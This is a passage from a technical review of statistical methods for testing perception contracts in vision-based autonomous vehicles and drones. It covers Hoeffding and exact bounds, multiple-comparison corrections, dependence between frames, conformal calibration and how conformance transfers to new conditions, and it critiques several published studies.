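A tester who sees no violation in 300 samples can thus claim a violation rate below 1%, and one who sees none in 30,000 can claim a rate below 1 in 10,000. To get a gap of 1 in 10,000 from Hoeffding's bound, the tester would need ln(20) / (2 · 0.0001²), or about 150 million samples. Anyone who uses Hoeffding's formula to plan a test for a very small violation rate will conclude that the test needs too many samples, when it may be feasible, at least in a simulator.

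A single violation raises the upper limit from 3/n to about 4.74/n, so the tester would need 47,400 samples instead of 30,000 to claim a rate below 1 in 10,000. But the tester has to choose the sample size beforehand. Suppose the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, and a tester stops after 30,000 samples if there are no violations, but otherwise continues to 47,400 and accepts the contract if there is only one violation in total. The chance of wrongly making the claim is then 7.6% instead of 5%, and it rises further if the tester allows more extensions.

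For failure rates much lower than this, even the exact method needs more data than anyone can label. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) examined whether developers could save data by testing redundant perception subsystems separately. This works well only if the subsystems' errors are almost uncorrelated. In its example of two subsystems with weakly correlated errors, the test still needed at least 15 billion frames, or 36.9 billion after correcting for running two tests, each on its own data.

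### Bounds for many regions at once

A correction of this kind also matters for maps of conformance by region. Hsieh and colleagues calculate that, with 300 images and δ = 0.1, a region's true precision is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. This bound holds for any single region chosen in advance. But their finest lane-keeping grid has 160 regions, and a reader who picks the regions with the highest measured precision will tend to pick ones where the sample overstated it.

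The standard remedy is to divide δ by the number of regions. The probability that at least one of 160 limits is wrong is at most the sum of their error probabilities, so setting δ = 0.1/160 for each region gives 90% confidence that every limit in the map is correct. The margin then grows from 6.2 to 11.1 points. Keeping it at 6.2 points would take about 960 images per region, or roughly 154,000 in total instead of 48,000.

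*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* applies this correction to the ranges of perception error. Its example, a car that has to climb out of a valley, has 11 such ranges, and the printed algorithm divides the error probability by 11. This covers the intervals within one state bin. The example has 37 × 29 = 1,073 state bins. By the same reasoning, guaranteeing that all their intervals are correct together would require dividing again by the number of bins that contain data. This would widen the intervals, but not drastically, because their width depends only on the logarithm of the error probability.

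### When the test data also fitted the contract

Hoeffding's bound is derived for an M that is fixed before the samples are drawn. LearnContract, the algorithm published by Li and colleagues, instead draws n samples and fits both the center and the radius of M to them. It sets the radius so that a share pr + ε of those samples lie inside, where pr is the desired conformance rate and ε is the chosen gap.

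Li and colleagues use Hoeffding's bound to conclude that the true conformance rate is at least pr. In *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) use the same procedure for contracts that guarantee stability. They state as a proposition that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the computed contract has a conformance rate of at least pr.

The objection to this comes from the conditions of Hoeffding's inequality, not from a published critique. Once M depends on the samples, whether output i lies in its set depends on all the other samples too, so the Zᵢ are no longer independent. Their expected value is also no longer the conformance rate on new data.

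Hoeffding's bound can fail completely when a contract is built from the same samples used to test it. Suppose M(xᵢ) contains only the observed output yᵢ at each sampled state, and M(x) is empty at every other state. The empirical conformance is 100%, and the bound with 40,000 samples would put the true rate above 99% with 99.9% confidence. But the true rate is zero, because a new state drawn from a continuous range will practically never match a sampled one.

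The bound can also fail for more ordinary contracts. Suppose a designer divides the airspace into 2,000 equally likely cells with 20 samples in each, fixes the centers in advance, and sets each cell's radius to the 19th smallest of its 20 errors. The empirical conformance is 95%, so the bound gives a conformance of at least 94.1% with 99.9% confidence. But a new error is equally likely to take any of the 21 possible ranks among the 20 old ones, and it lies within the radius if it takes one of the lowest 19. The expected conformance on new data is therefore 19/21, or 90.5%, and with 2,000 cells the actual figure will be very close to that.

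With 200 cells of 200 samples each, and the 190th smallest error as the radius, the expected conformance is 190/201, or 94.5%, and the claim is true. The harm from measuring conformance on the fitting data depends on how flexible the contract is relative to the amount of data. There is no harm if the designer fixes the center and the shape of the radius function beforehand and fits only a common scale factor, because the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality then gives the same margin as Hoeffding's bound for any δ up to 50%. Conformal prediction also fits a single number, but on separate data.

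LearnContract fits two functions of the state. If these have a few dozen coefficients between them, 40,000 samples leave little room for overfitting, which is typically on the order of the number of coefficients divided by the number of samples. The landing contract may well have a true conformance rate above 90% on the distribution used for fitting, but the 99.9% confidence figure is unproven.

### Fresh data or a bound for every possible contract

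The simplest remedy is to freeze the contract and draw new samples. Hsieh and colleagues do this by collecting a separate testing set for each region, so Hoeffding's bound applies to each region as stated. The new sample can be much smaller than the one used for fitting. With the exact bound, about 8,500 images would be enough for the landing system.

Sun and colleagues also tested their inverse contract on separate data. After training on 5,000 measurements, they flew the quadcopter by hand until it had made about 300 new measurements of the landing pad, and they report an error rate of 0.19%. That rate can't come from 300 measurements, since a single violation would already be 0.33%. If it means one violation in about 526 measurements, the exact 95% upper limit on the error rate is 0.9%. With no violations in 300 measurements, the limit would be 1%. Either way, the test supports an error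 rate below about 1%, and only if successive measurements in one flight are independent.

Instead of collecting fresh data, a designer can reuse the fitting data with a bound that covers every contract the fitting procedure could have returned. If there are K candidate contracts, replacing δ by δ/K in Hoeffding's bound makes it hold for all of them at once, including the one selected. For simple contracts, this widens the margin by only a few points. With 40,000 samples and 99.9% confidence, 1,000 candidates raise the margin from 0.9 to 1.3 points. A contract with 20 coefficients stored as 16-bit numbers is one of 2³²⁰ candidates, which raises the margin to 5.3 points.

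Neural networks are another matter. Theorem 1 of Sun and colleagues is a bound of this kind for their learned inverse contract. With d for the number of parameters in the network and N for the number of independent training samples, it states that, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2Nε²),

error ≤ average training loss + (12L/a) · √(d/N) + ε.

The training loss is a smoothed count of violations. For each sample, the network's output gives a number g, which is below 1 if the true position lies inside the ellipsoid. The loss is (g − 1)/a + 1, clipped to the range 0 to 1, where the designer chooses the constant a. L limits how fast g can change with the parameters.

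Sun and colleagues describe a network with hidden layers of 64 and 128 neurons and 12 outputs. If its input has 15 numbers, 12 for the quadcopter's state and 3 for the perceived position of the pad, it has

(15 · 64 + 64) + (64 · 128 + 128) + (128 · 12 + 12) = 10,892 parameters.

With N = 5,000, √(d/N) is 1.48, and the middle term is 17.7 · L/a. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the theorem gives a useful bound only if L/a is below 0.056. Choosing a larger a does not help, because g is never negative and every sample then has a loss of at least 1 − 1/a. The right-hand side therefore stays above 1 for any a unless L is below 0.056. Sun and colleagues do not report L, but such a small value would be surprising for a network of this size. If L/a were 1, reducing the middle term to one percentage point would take about 16 billion training samples.

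Sun and colleagues note that a larger network can fit the data better but increases the middle term. Their theorem is correct, and it shows that the error approaches the training loss as N grows. However, it can't support a numerical claim from 5,000 samples, while a few hundred independent test measurements can.

### Removing difficult conditions

Fresh data also solve a problem that arises when designers use the results to help choose the environment set. Li and colleagues did this when they repeatedly removed the worst light conditions from their 80,000 landing samples. They calculated that an empirical conformance of 85.8% would guarantee 85% at each stage. The measured values were higher, and they concluded that refinement preserves conformance.

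| Refinements | Samples left | Conformance among them | Conforming samples as a share of the original 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80,000 | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| 3 | 71,215 | 87.5% | 77.9% |
| 6 | 62,638 | 89.1% | 69.8% |

The last column follows from the other two. It falls because the contract does not cover the excluded conditions. Excluding conditions is a legitimate way to define where a system may operate, provided that something keeps the aircraft from landing in the excluded light. But over the original range of conditions, the share of outputs that the contract accounts for has fallen by 16 percentage points.

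A light condition may look bad because perception is bad in it or because its samples were unlucky. Removing it raises the measured conformance either way, but raises the true conformance only in the first case. Suppose all conditions had the same true violation rate of 14.1% and a designer divided them into 100 patches with 800 samples each. Removing the 22% of patches with the most violations would raise the measured conformance of an unchanged contract by about half a percentage point, purely by chance. With 1,000 patches of 80 samples each, the gain would be about 1.5 points.

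Chance is unlikely to explain most of what refinement achieved in the landing study. In their main experiment, Li and colleagues simulated ten new landings in conditions that the algorithm had removed, and eight violated the safety requirement. Even with only ten runs, the exact 95% lower limit for the failure rate is 49%, so these conditions are dangerous.

The rise to 89.1% is also odd because a quantile regression with a constant term puts almost exactly its target share of the fitting data inside the contract. Refitting with a target of about 85.8% should therefore have given about 85.8% every time. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference.

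In its general form, the refinement algorithm avoids part of this problem because it draws a new sample every time it changes the environment set, so luck in the old sample can't affect the new one. But it still fits each contract to the sample it uses for the bound, and it makes many attempts. The landing contract took 12 refinements, so the algorithm fitted 13 contracts, each with an error probability of 0.1%, for a combined error probability of up to 1.3%. The drone contract took 23 refinements, and the combined error probability for its 24 contracts, at 1% each, could be as high as 24%.

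This worst case matters because the algorithm stops when a contract passes the correctness check, and small sets pass more easily than large ones. The algorithm is therefore more likely to return a contract that came out too small by chance. Dividing δ by 24 would solve this but would require about 9,700 samples per attempt instead of 5,760. Testing the final contract once on fresh data would require fewer extra samples and would also deal with the fitting.

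### Frames from the same run

The 30 simulated landings that Li and colleagues ran after fitting the landing contract are fresh data in this sense. Of about 30,000 outputs, 98.6% lay inside the contract. If the outputs were independent samples, Hoeffding's margin would be √(2.996/60,000), or 0.7 percentage points, and the true rate would be at least 97.9% with 95% confidence.

But only the landings are independent, not the frames within each landing. Hoeffding's inequality also works for numbers anywhere between 0 and 1, so a tester can apply it to the 30 fractions of conforming outputs, one per landing. With n = 30, the margin is √(2.996/60), or 22 percentage points, and the lower limit drops to about 76%.

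The glare example, in which 3% of light conditions make every output a violation, shows why the larger margin is needed. Thirty landings in randomly chosen light have a 0.97³⁰, or about 40%, chance of missing the bad conditions entirely. When that happens, the tester sees 30,000 conforming frames, applies the 3/n rule to them and reports a violation rate below 1 in 10,000. The true rate of 3% is 300 times that limit. Applying the rule to the 30 landings instead gives an upper limit of about 10%, which is above the true rate.

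Most real data lie between full independence and complete dependence. Statisticians describe the position by the intraclass correlation ρ, the correlation between two samples from the same group. If n samples come in groups of m, the variance of their average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as for independent samples, so they are worth about

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 30 landings of 1,000 frames, even a slight correlation has a large effect. The margins in the table come from inserting n_eff into Hoeffding's formula, which is a rule of thumb for the values of ρ between 0 and 1.

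| Correlation ρ within a landing | Effective number of samples | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 0.7 points |
| 0.01 | 2,730 | 2.3 points |
| 0.1 | 297 | 7.1 points |
| 0.5 | 60 | 15.8 points |
| 1 | 30 | 22.3 points |

Without a count of violations per landing, ρ is unknown for this sample. It would be close to zero if the violations were spread evenly across the landings. If they all came from one landing, ρ would be about 0.4, and the 30,000 frames would be equivalent to about 70 independent samples.

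Correlations of this size occur in practice. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) audits a benchmark for recognizing drone intent, which has 176 sequences from only 22 flight programs, each rendered eight times. The intraclass correlation was 0.680 for one measured quantity and 0.826 for another, so the 176 sequences carried as much information as 30.6 and 26.0 independent ones, respectively. Each program supplied only eight sequences, whereas a landing supplies 1,000 frames.

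The correlation between errors depends on their cause. *The missing link* (2021), a paper on safety arguments for automated driving, gives the example of a car that repeatedly misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle, gets that vehicle's speed wrong and turns left in front of it. If rain or snow disturbs the sensor, the paper treats the error in each frame as independent of the others. If the cause is the oncoming vehicle's reflective surface, the error recurs in every frame because the surface doesn't change. Glare on a runway also persists from frame to frame.

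The mathematical model of the environment can hide the dependence between frames from the same trajectory. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, the environment changes at random at every time step. Frames from the same trajectory then have independent disturbances, so the method can reasonably count each frame as a separate sample in its state bin. If a real fog bank lasted for the whole trajectory, counting frames this way would make the intervals much too narrow.

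Farooq et al. (2026), in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, calculate performance per recording in their main statistical comparisons, because neighboring frames are related in time and counting each one separately would inflate the sample size. Their analysis of early warnings uses 86 unsafe events for each configuration, far fewer than the number of frames.

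When testing perception contracts, adding runs makes a measured rate much more precise than lengthening runs or raising the frame rate does. Astorga and colleagues tested their lane-keeping contracts on at least 320,000 outputs from 800 runs. The 95% margin for a rate measured on all of them would be 0.2 points counted by frame, but it is 4.3 points counted by run, which is still far smaller than 22. In a simulator, a tester can also take one image from each of many separately drawn states and conditions, which makes the samples independent without requiring more images. This doesn't work for pipelines with memory, such as the racing drone's particle filter.

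A tester who needs to know what fraction of landings contain any violation can apply the 3/n rule to landings directly. After about 300 landings without a violation, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of landings contain one. For comparison, Hoeffding's bound would require about 15,000 landings to determine the average conformance rate to within one percentage point.

With real aircraft, even separate landings may not be independent. Thirty landings flown over three days share three sets of weather conditions, three sun positions and perhaps three camera calibrations. If these conditions cause perception to fail, the sample contains three independent units, and Hoeffding's 95% margin is 71 percentage points.

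## Setting the contract's size by conformal prediction

The bounds above start from a finished contract. In split conformal prediction, the designer first picks a conformance rate, then uses a separate labeled sample, the calibration sample, to determine how large the sets M(x) must be to reach it. Unlike LearnContract, this method does not reuse the fitting samples for its confidence claim.

### From calibration scores to a radius

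*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a version of conformal prediction that suits ball-shaped contracts. The method puts an interval around a model's prediction. For a contract, the true state x replaces the model's input, and the perception output y replaces the quantity the model predicts.

1. On one sample, fit a center c(x) and a positive function u(x), which is a rough guess at the size of the error in state x. The radius from a quantile regression will do.
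2. Draw n calibration samples that played no part in step 1, and compute the scaled error of each one: sᵢ = ‖yᵢ − c(xᵢ)‖ / u(xᵢ).
3. Choose an acceptable violation rate α, sort the n scores from smallest to largest, and take the score of rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the multiplier q.
4. Let M(x) be the ball with center c(x) and radius q · u(x).

For a new sample, the conformance rate then satisfies

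1 − α ≤ P(y ∈ M(x)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1),

where the upper limit also requires that no two scores are equal.

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. A new output lies in its set exactly when its score is at most q. If the new score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 ranks, the chance that it takes one of the lowest k is k/(n + 1). The same argument gave a conformance of 19/21 for the cells with 20 samples each, but here the designer chooses k so that the chance is at least 1 − α.

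As an invented example, suppose u(x) for the landing system's height estimate is 0.5 m plus 0.2% of the distance to the touchdown point. The designer accepts a violation rate of 10% and has 999 calibration images, so k is 900. If the 900th smallest score is 1.7, the permitted error is 1.7 · 2.5 = 4.25 m at a distance of 1,000 m and 1.7 · 0.9 = 1.53 m at 200 m. An estimate 2 m from the center therefore conforms to the contract at 1,000 m but violates it at 200 m.

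The correctness check can still fail for these sets. Suppose it succeeds only for multipliers up to 1.4. The designer can't shrink the sets to a multiplier of 1.4 and keep the 90% guarantee, but can count how many calibration scores are at most 1.4. If there are 850, the empirical conformance is 85.1%. Hoeffding's margin also covers this choice because the designer fitted only a common scale factor, so the true rate is at least 81% with 95% confidence.

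The guarantee holds however bad the neural network is and however poorly u(x) matches its errors, but a poor match gives sets of the wrong size. If u(x) were constant in the example, the same radius would apply to the whole approach, and it would be too large near the runway or too small far away. Angelopoulos and Bates therefore treat the choice of score as what determines whether the sets are useful.

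Conformal prediction assumes only that the calibration samples and the new sample are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same if their order changes. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but a thousand calibration frames from one landing and a new frame from the next day's landing are not, because the calibration frames share lighting conditions that differ from the new frame's.

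### What the chosen rate averages over

The probability in the guarantee is taken over the random draws of both the calibration sample and the new sample. If many designers each drew their own 999 images and followed the steps above with α = 0.1, the conformance rates of their contracts would average 90%, but any one designer's contract may have a higher or lower rate.

For independent samples, the conformance rate of a contract, given its calibration sample, follows exactly a Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − l and l, where l = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋. For n = 999 and α = 0.1, the parameters are 900 and 100, the mean is 0.9 and the standard deviation is about 0.009.

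| Calibration samples | Mean conformance rate | Standard deviation | One calibration sample in 20 gives a rate below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 90% | 3.0 points | 84.7% |
| 999 | 90% | 0.9 points | 88.4% |
| 9,999 | 90% | 0.3 points | 89.5% |

Even with 999 samples, nearly half of all designers would end up with a contract whose rate is slightly below 90%. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) also distinguishes the mean of the Beta distribution, which is all the guarantee controls, from its lower tail, which determines how often a designer gets a bad calibration sample. An average of 90% over other people's calibration samples gives little assurance to someone certifying one aircraft.

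To be 95% confident that the contract in hand reaches 90% conformance, a designer with 999 samples needs a rank of about 915 instead of 900. This is the Clopper-Pearson calculation again, because the conformance rate of a contract whose multiplier has rank k follows the same Beta distribution that gives the exact lower limit for k conforming outputs out of n. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) uses the inverse of this distribution to calculate how many calibration samples a given confidence requires. This guarantee needs a stronger assumption than the guarantee on the average, for which exchangeability is enough. The corresponding theorem in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) assumes independent samples from one distribution.

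Li and colleagues could have used this calculation to repair the landing contract by fitting the center and radius to 35,000 of their 40,000 samples and keeping 5,000 for calibration. For 99.9% confidence in a rate of 90%, the multiplier would be roughly the 4,565th smallest calibration score, which puts 91.3% of the calibration samples inside the contract. They aimed for 91% on the fitting data, so the sets would have grown only slightly, and the confidence figure would have been proven. The multiplier would also have shown whether the fit carries over to new data. If u(x) is a radius that already holds the desired share of the fitting data, a multiplier close to 1 means that the fit does carry over, and one well above 1 is a sign of overfitting.

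The average over calibration samples and the rate for one calibration sample are both averaged over states, so the contract can hold less often in particular states. A landing contract could fail at every point in the last 230 m of the approach, hold everywhere else, and still reach the guaranteed 90% over an approach at constant speed.

No method can guarantee useful coverage in every state without further assumptions. A good u(x) brings the rates in different states closer together, but how close has to be measured on data. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) therefore treats measuring coverage in individual states as a separate task. The simplest such measurement is a map of conformance by region, like those of Hsieh and colleagues. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest reporting the lowest coverage rate among the groups.

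A designer can also calibrate each region separately, which guarantees the chosen rate on average within each region but requires a full calibration sample for each. Another approach starts from a finite grid of states. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024), a survey, describes how to extend error bounds from the grid points to the states between them by assuming that the sensor's measurements and the resulting estimates change continuously with the state. This assumption is more plausible for a camera in steady light than for a camera that might face the sun after a small turn.

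### Calibrating on whole runs

A rate per image does not translate easily into a rate per landing. Conformal prediction can bound the rate per landing directly if the designer treats the whole landing as one sample. The score of run j is its largest scaled error,

Sⱼ = maxₜ ‖yₜ − c(xₜ)‖ / u(xₜ),

and the multiplier is the score of rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ among n calibration runs. If the score of a new run is at most q, every output in that run lies in its set. The probability that a new run contains any violation at all is therefore at most α.

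Only the runs have to be exchangeable, so frames within a run may depend on each other in any way. The method therefore works for pipelines with memory, such as the racing drone's particle filter, as long as the calibration flights start and proceed in the same way as the flights where the contract is used.

A smaller α requires more runs. For α = 1%, the rank is ⌈0.99(n + 1)⌉, which is larger than n unless there are at least 99 runs. With fewer runs, no score has the required rank, so only the set of all outputs has the guarantee. An α of 5% requires at least 19 runs, and an α of 0.1% at least 999. With the 30 simulated landings of Li and colleagues, the smallest α a designer could have guaranteed is 1/31, or 3.2%.

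With exactly 99 runs, the multiplier for the 1% level is the largest score, so the contract has to contain the worst output among roughly 99,000 images. One landing in bad light can set the radius for the whole contract. In the example where glare spoils 3% of landings, a sample of 99 has a 95% chance of including at least one spoiled landing. The multiplier would then be so large that the correctness check would almost certainly fail. It should fail, because no contract of useful size holds in 99% of landings when glare spoils 3% of them.

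With 99 runs, the 1% bound also holds only on average over calibration samples. In 37% of such samples, the true share of runs with a violation is above 1%, and in one in 20 it is above 3%. To be 95% confident that the share is at most 1%, the designer needs 299 runs, practically the same number as for a direct test with no violations.

Another approach is to calibrate each time step separately and divide α among the steps. For 90 steps and a total of 5%, each step would get 0.056%, which requires at least 1,799 runs instead of 19. The resulting bounds are also usually loose, because they don't account for the tendency of errors in a run to occur together. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) keeps the whole-run score but gives each time step its own weight. It fits the weights on one set of runs to make the bounds tight, then sets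 the final size on another. In the notation above, u depends on the time step instead of the state.

### Bounds that depend on the state

In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (February 2025), Waite and colleagues make the bounds depend on the state instead of the time step. They divide the states into M regions and give each region one bound ηᵢ on the perception error. This produces a perception contract centered on the true value, with a constant radius within each region.

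A run's score for a region is its largest error there over all time steps, so α only has to be divided among the regions. Waite and colleagues give each of the M regions α/M. The chance that a run violates the bound in a given region is then at most α/M, and the chance that it violates any of the bounds is at most the sum of these chances over the regions, which is α.

The same group, Geng and colleagues, extended the method in December 2025. The new version lets the shares αᵢ differ as long as they sum to α. Giving a larger share to a region with large errors can lower its bound considerably, while a region with small errors can receive a smaller share with little increase in its bound. The extension also allows regions in more than one dimension.

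Both studies use a genetic algorithm to choose the region borders. In the later study, it starts from 1,000 random partitions, keeps the better half in each of 100 generations, and replaces the rest with combinations and random variations of the survivors. A partition is better if its error bounds are small, especially in regions the vehicle visits often and at early time steps, since early errors have more time to grow in the reachability analysis. Waite and colleagues also tried simulated annealing, another random search method, but it gave larger reachable sets. When the later method merges an empty region, it picks the neighbor with the lowest error bound, which is the most optimistic choice.

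This search would invalidate the guarantee if it used the calibration runs, because it would favor borders that happen to make the errors in those runs look small. Both groups of experiments avoid this by using separate runs for the regions and the bounds. Each system has 4,000 simulated runs, including 2,000 for testing. For the first system, 500 of the remaining runs determine the regions and 1,500 determine the bounds. For the second, 1,000 runs are used for each.

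The first system is Mountain Car, a standard benchmark in which a car with a weak engine has to roll up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb the other. A neural network estimates the car's position from a grayscale image of 400 × 600 pixels. Each run lasts 90 steps, and the target is a 95% chance that a run contains no violation. The remaining 5% is split equally among seven regions. If every run visits a region, the bound for that region is the 1,491st smallest of 1,500 scores. The bound therefore depends on the ten largest scores, which leaves some uncertainty in it even with 1,500 runs.

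Waite and colleagues compared the widest reachable set over the 90 steps, on a track 1.8 units long. The width was 0.939 with a single bound for all states, 0.203 with seven regions of equal size, and 0.115 with seven optimized regions. The time-based method gave 0.225, but they had fitted its weights to only 100 runs. When Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 200 runs for the weights, the time-based width fell to 0.177. The optimized state-dependent bounds still gave a narrower set, by 35% instead of 49%.

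The second system is a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner in 50 steps, or five seconds. A neural network and a particle filter use 21 lidar readings to estimate its heading and distance from a reference path. Most of the error occurs near the corner. For each system, the table compares the best state-dependent bounds with the best time-based bounds, meaning those that gave the smallest total reachable set. The total is the sum of the set's widths over all steps for Mountain Car and of its areas for the racing car.

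| System | Error bounds | Total reachable set | Test runs without a violation | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 7 regions | 4.360 | 95.2% | 256 hours |
| Mountain Car | time-based | 5.508 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Racing car | 9 regions | 2.456 m² | 97.5% | 213 hours |
| Racing car | time-based | 2.469 m² | 94.6% | 196 hours |

For Mountain Car, the total shrinks by 21%, but the computation takes five times as long. Much of the extra time arises when a reachable set crosses the border between two regions and the software has to follow both parts separately. For the racing car, the total shrinks by only 0.5%. The distance from the wall that the analysis can guarantee is a more useful measure there, and it rises from at most 19.99 cm with time-based bounds to 20.95 cm with these nine regions. Letting the shares of α differ also has little effect. It reduces the racing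 car's total from 2.498 to 2.456 m² and leaves the Mountain Car total with seven regions practically unchanged.

The fourth column is the whole-run conformance rate on held-out data, which papers in this literature rarely report. Waite and colleagues set aside 2,000 test runs but did not publish the rate. Geng and colleagues published it for 12 variants of their method on each system. For Mountain Car, the rates range from 94.7% to 96.1%, and five of the 12 are below the 95% target.

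These five results do not contradict the guarantee. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that a measured rate varies with the random draw of both the calibration sample and the test sample, which together produce a Beta-Binomial distribution. With 1,500 calibration runs, 2,000 test runs and a target of 95%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so 94.7% is well within the normal range. The 12 variants also share their test runs, so the same few unlucky runs can lower several rates at once. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend shuffling the calibration and test data at least 100 times and averaging the results. This would take little compute here, because measuring conformance doesn't require the long reachability analysis.

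For the racing car, the rates lie between 96.6% and 97.7%, and most are too far above 95% to be due to chance. Geng and colleagues think this happens because the method adds the regional probabilities, which is exact only if no run violates the bounds in more than one region. If a run violates them in several regions near the corner, the sum counts it several times. The contract then has about half the violations the designer allowed, and its sets are larger than necessary. A single whole-run score, with u(x) constant in each region, would avoid the addition. For future work, Geng and colleagues propose the similar idea of optimizing the regional bounds together, as the time-based method does with its weights.

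Both studies present Mountain Car as a test under distribution shift because the network was trained on images with varying contrast and then had to work with blurred ones. But the calibration runs had the same blur as the test runs. Conformal prediction makes no assumption about the network's training data, so the guarantee covers this blur because the calibration runs included it. If the blur became stronger after calibration, the new runs would not be exchangeable with the calibration runs, and the 95% guarantee would no longer apply.

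## What happens to conformance under new conditions and with real cameras

A measured conformance rate applies only to the distribution from which the samples were drawn. Vehicles in use encounter weather, roads and cameras that differ from those in the sample, and the bounds described so far do not limit how far the rate can fall under those conditions. Miao and colleagues account for this by defining a contract that requires conformance only in a chosen subset of possible environments. Even within that subset, they rely on tests because the perception pipeline depends on the environment in complex ways.

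There is little evidence on how well contracts hold outside the conditions they were fitted to, and most of it comes from simulators. The most direct measurements of the change from synthetic images to a real camera are for spacecraft, not cars or aircraft.

### Frozen and refitted contracts

In a test of a frozen contract, a tester applies a finished contract unchanged to new images and counts the violations. This measures how well conformance transfers. If a designer instead fits a new contract to the new images, its conformance rate is almost no evidence of transfer, because the designer chose that rate. For example, a quantile regression with a target of 91% puts about 91% of its fitting samples inside the contract in both clear air and fog. The radius will be larger in fog, however, and the correctness check may then fail.

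The perception system has to stay the same too. If engineers retrain the neural network on the new images, its errors change, and the test compares the new network with a contract for the old one.

How much conformance a frozen contract loses depends on the size of its sets. Suppose a pipeline's height errors are normally distributed around the center of M with standard deviation σ, and a new condition either doubles every error or adds a constant bias of σ.

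| Conformance when fitted | Radius | After errors double | After a bias of σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.04σ | 40% | 49% |
| 90% | 1.64σ | 59% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 3.29σ | 90% | 98.9% |

When errors double, conformance falls by 30 percentage points for the contract with the smallest sets and by only 10 for the one with the largest. But the violation rate of the contract with the largest sets rises from 0.1% to 10%, so a landing with 1,000 outputs would have about 100 violations instead of one. The table only illustrates the mechanism, because real errors are rarely normally distributed.

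The 30 simulated landings on which conformance rose from 92.4% to 98.6% also tested a frozen contract. However, only the aircraft's states differed from the fitting sample, since the light conditions came from the same environment set.

### New roads, light and crops in a simulator

In 2022, Hsieh and colleagues varied the environment in both of their simulated systems. The lane-keeping car drove on roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. The crop robot drove through five fields, three with corn at different stages of growth and two with tobacco. They sampled these conditions uniformly for fitting and again for testing, so most of their results are for conditions also used in fitting.

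They also pooled the conditions, so each heatmap cell shows one rate across all the roads and both kinds of light for the car, or across all five fields for the crop robot. They give no figures for individual conditions, and a pooled rate can hide a very low one. A 90% rate for the crop robot could mean that the contract held for every output in four fields but only half the outputs in the fifth. For the car, which has six combinations of road and light, a pooled 90% could include a combination at 40%. Since the environment stays constant during a run, a robot in the bad field would face the low rate throughout the run.

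In their one comparison between environments, Hsieh and colleagues found that precision rose in the same cells of the map when they tested on two-lane roads only. It is unclear whether they froze the contract or fitted new ones. Their explanation, that the same radius can cover more samples when the environment varies less, suggests a frozen contract. But they also refer to six contracts, three for each set of roads, and list a separate computing time for each, which suggests that they fitted new ones.

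If they did freeze the contract, higher conformance on two-lane roads implies lower conformance on the other roads. For example, if a cell has 80% conformance across all three kinds of road, weighted equally, and 90% on two-lane roads, the average for four-lane and six-lane roads must be 75%. Whether or not they froze the contract, the test moved to a narrower range of conditions that the fitting data already included, whereas a vehicle that leaves its environment set meets conditions outside that set.

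### Flights outside the accepted environments

A year after the lane-keeping study, Li and colleagues tested conditions that their refinement algorithm had excluded. Eight of the ten landings they simulated there broke the safety requirement, whereas all 30 landings in the accepted conditions had met it. For the racing drone, the accepted conditions form a ball-like region around clear air and bright light. The simulated drone met the requirement in all 20 flights inside this region and broke it in 19 of 20 flights outside.

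These figures measure safety, not conformance. Li and colleagues counted failed flights and did not report how many outputs fell outside M(x).

Each of the eight failed landings must have contained at least one contract violation, and so must each of the 19 failed drone flights. The correctness proof depends on the contract, the controller and the dynamics, but not on the light, so an aircraft that starts from a permitted initial state and receives only conforming outputs meets the requirement in any light. The 49% lower limit on the failure rate of the landings is therefore also a lower limit on the share of landings with a violation. The corresponding limit for the drone is 78%.

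The violation rate per output is unknown. The argument would hold even if each failed landing had only one violation, which would be a rate below 0.1% at about 1,000 outputs per landing. The true rate is probably far higher, because a controller can usually recover from one bad estimate.

Another of their experiments shows why failed flights are an unreliable substitute for counting contract violations. They started the aircraft from a different set of initial positions, and the algorithm returned a combination of positions and light conditions as a counterexample. All 30 simulated landings from it broke the requirement. The algorithm returns such a counterexample when the whole computed reachable set lies outside the permitted boxes at some time step, so even an aircraft whose outputs all conform would be certain to leave the boxes. The 30 failures are therefore compatible with a conformance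 rate of 100%.

The excluded conditions also differ from unexamined ones, because the algorithm removed them for producing estimates far from the truth. A high failure rate among them mainly confirms that it removed the right ones. Li and colleagues picked the test conditions at random from everything outside the accepted set, including points far from its border. Their results don't show how quickly conformance falls just outside the border, where an aircraft will probably be if the light worsens during an approach.

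Li and colleagues list distribution shift as a limitation of their method. The properties they prove for the algorithm are meaningful only if the sampling distribution stays the same in deployment, and they call for ways to detect and adapt to changes in it.

All of these flights took place in simulators, so the conformance rates of 72.4% and 93.6% both come from rendered images. The drone's simulator is about as close to a real camera as a simulator gets. It is a neural radiance field, a model that learns a scene from photographs and renders it from new viewpoints. Li and colleagues built it to mimic their laboratory and ran the same estimation code that they use on their real drone.

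### A frozen contract on a real quadcopter

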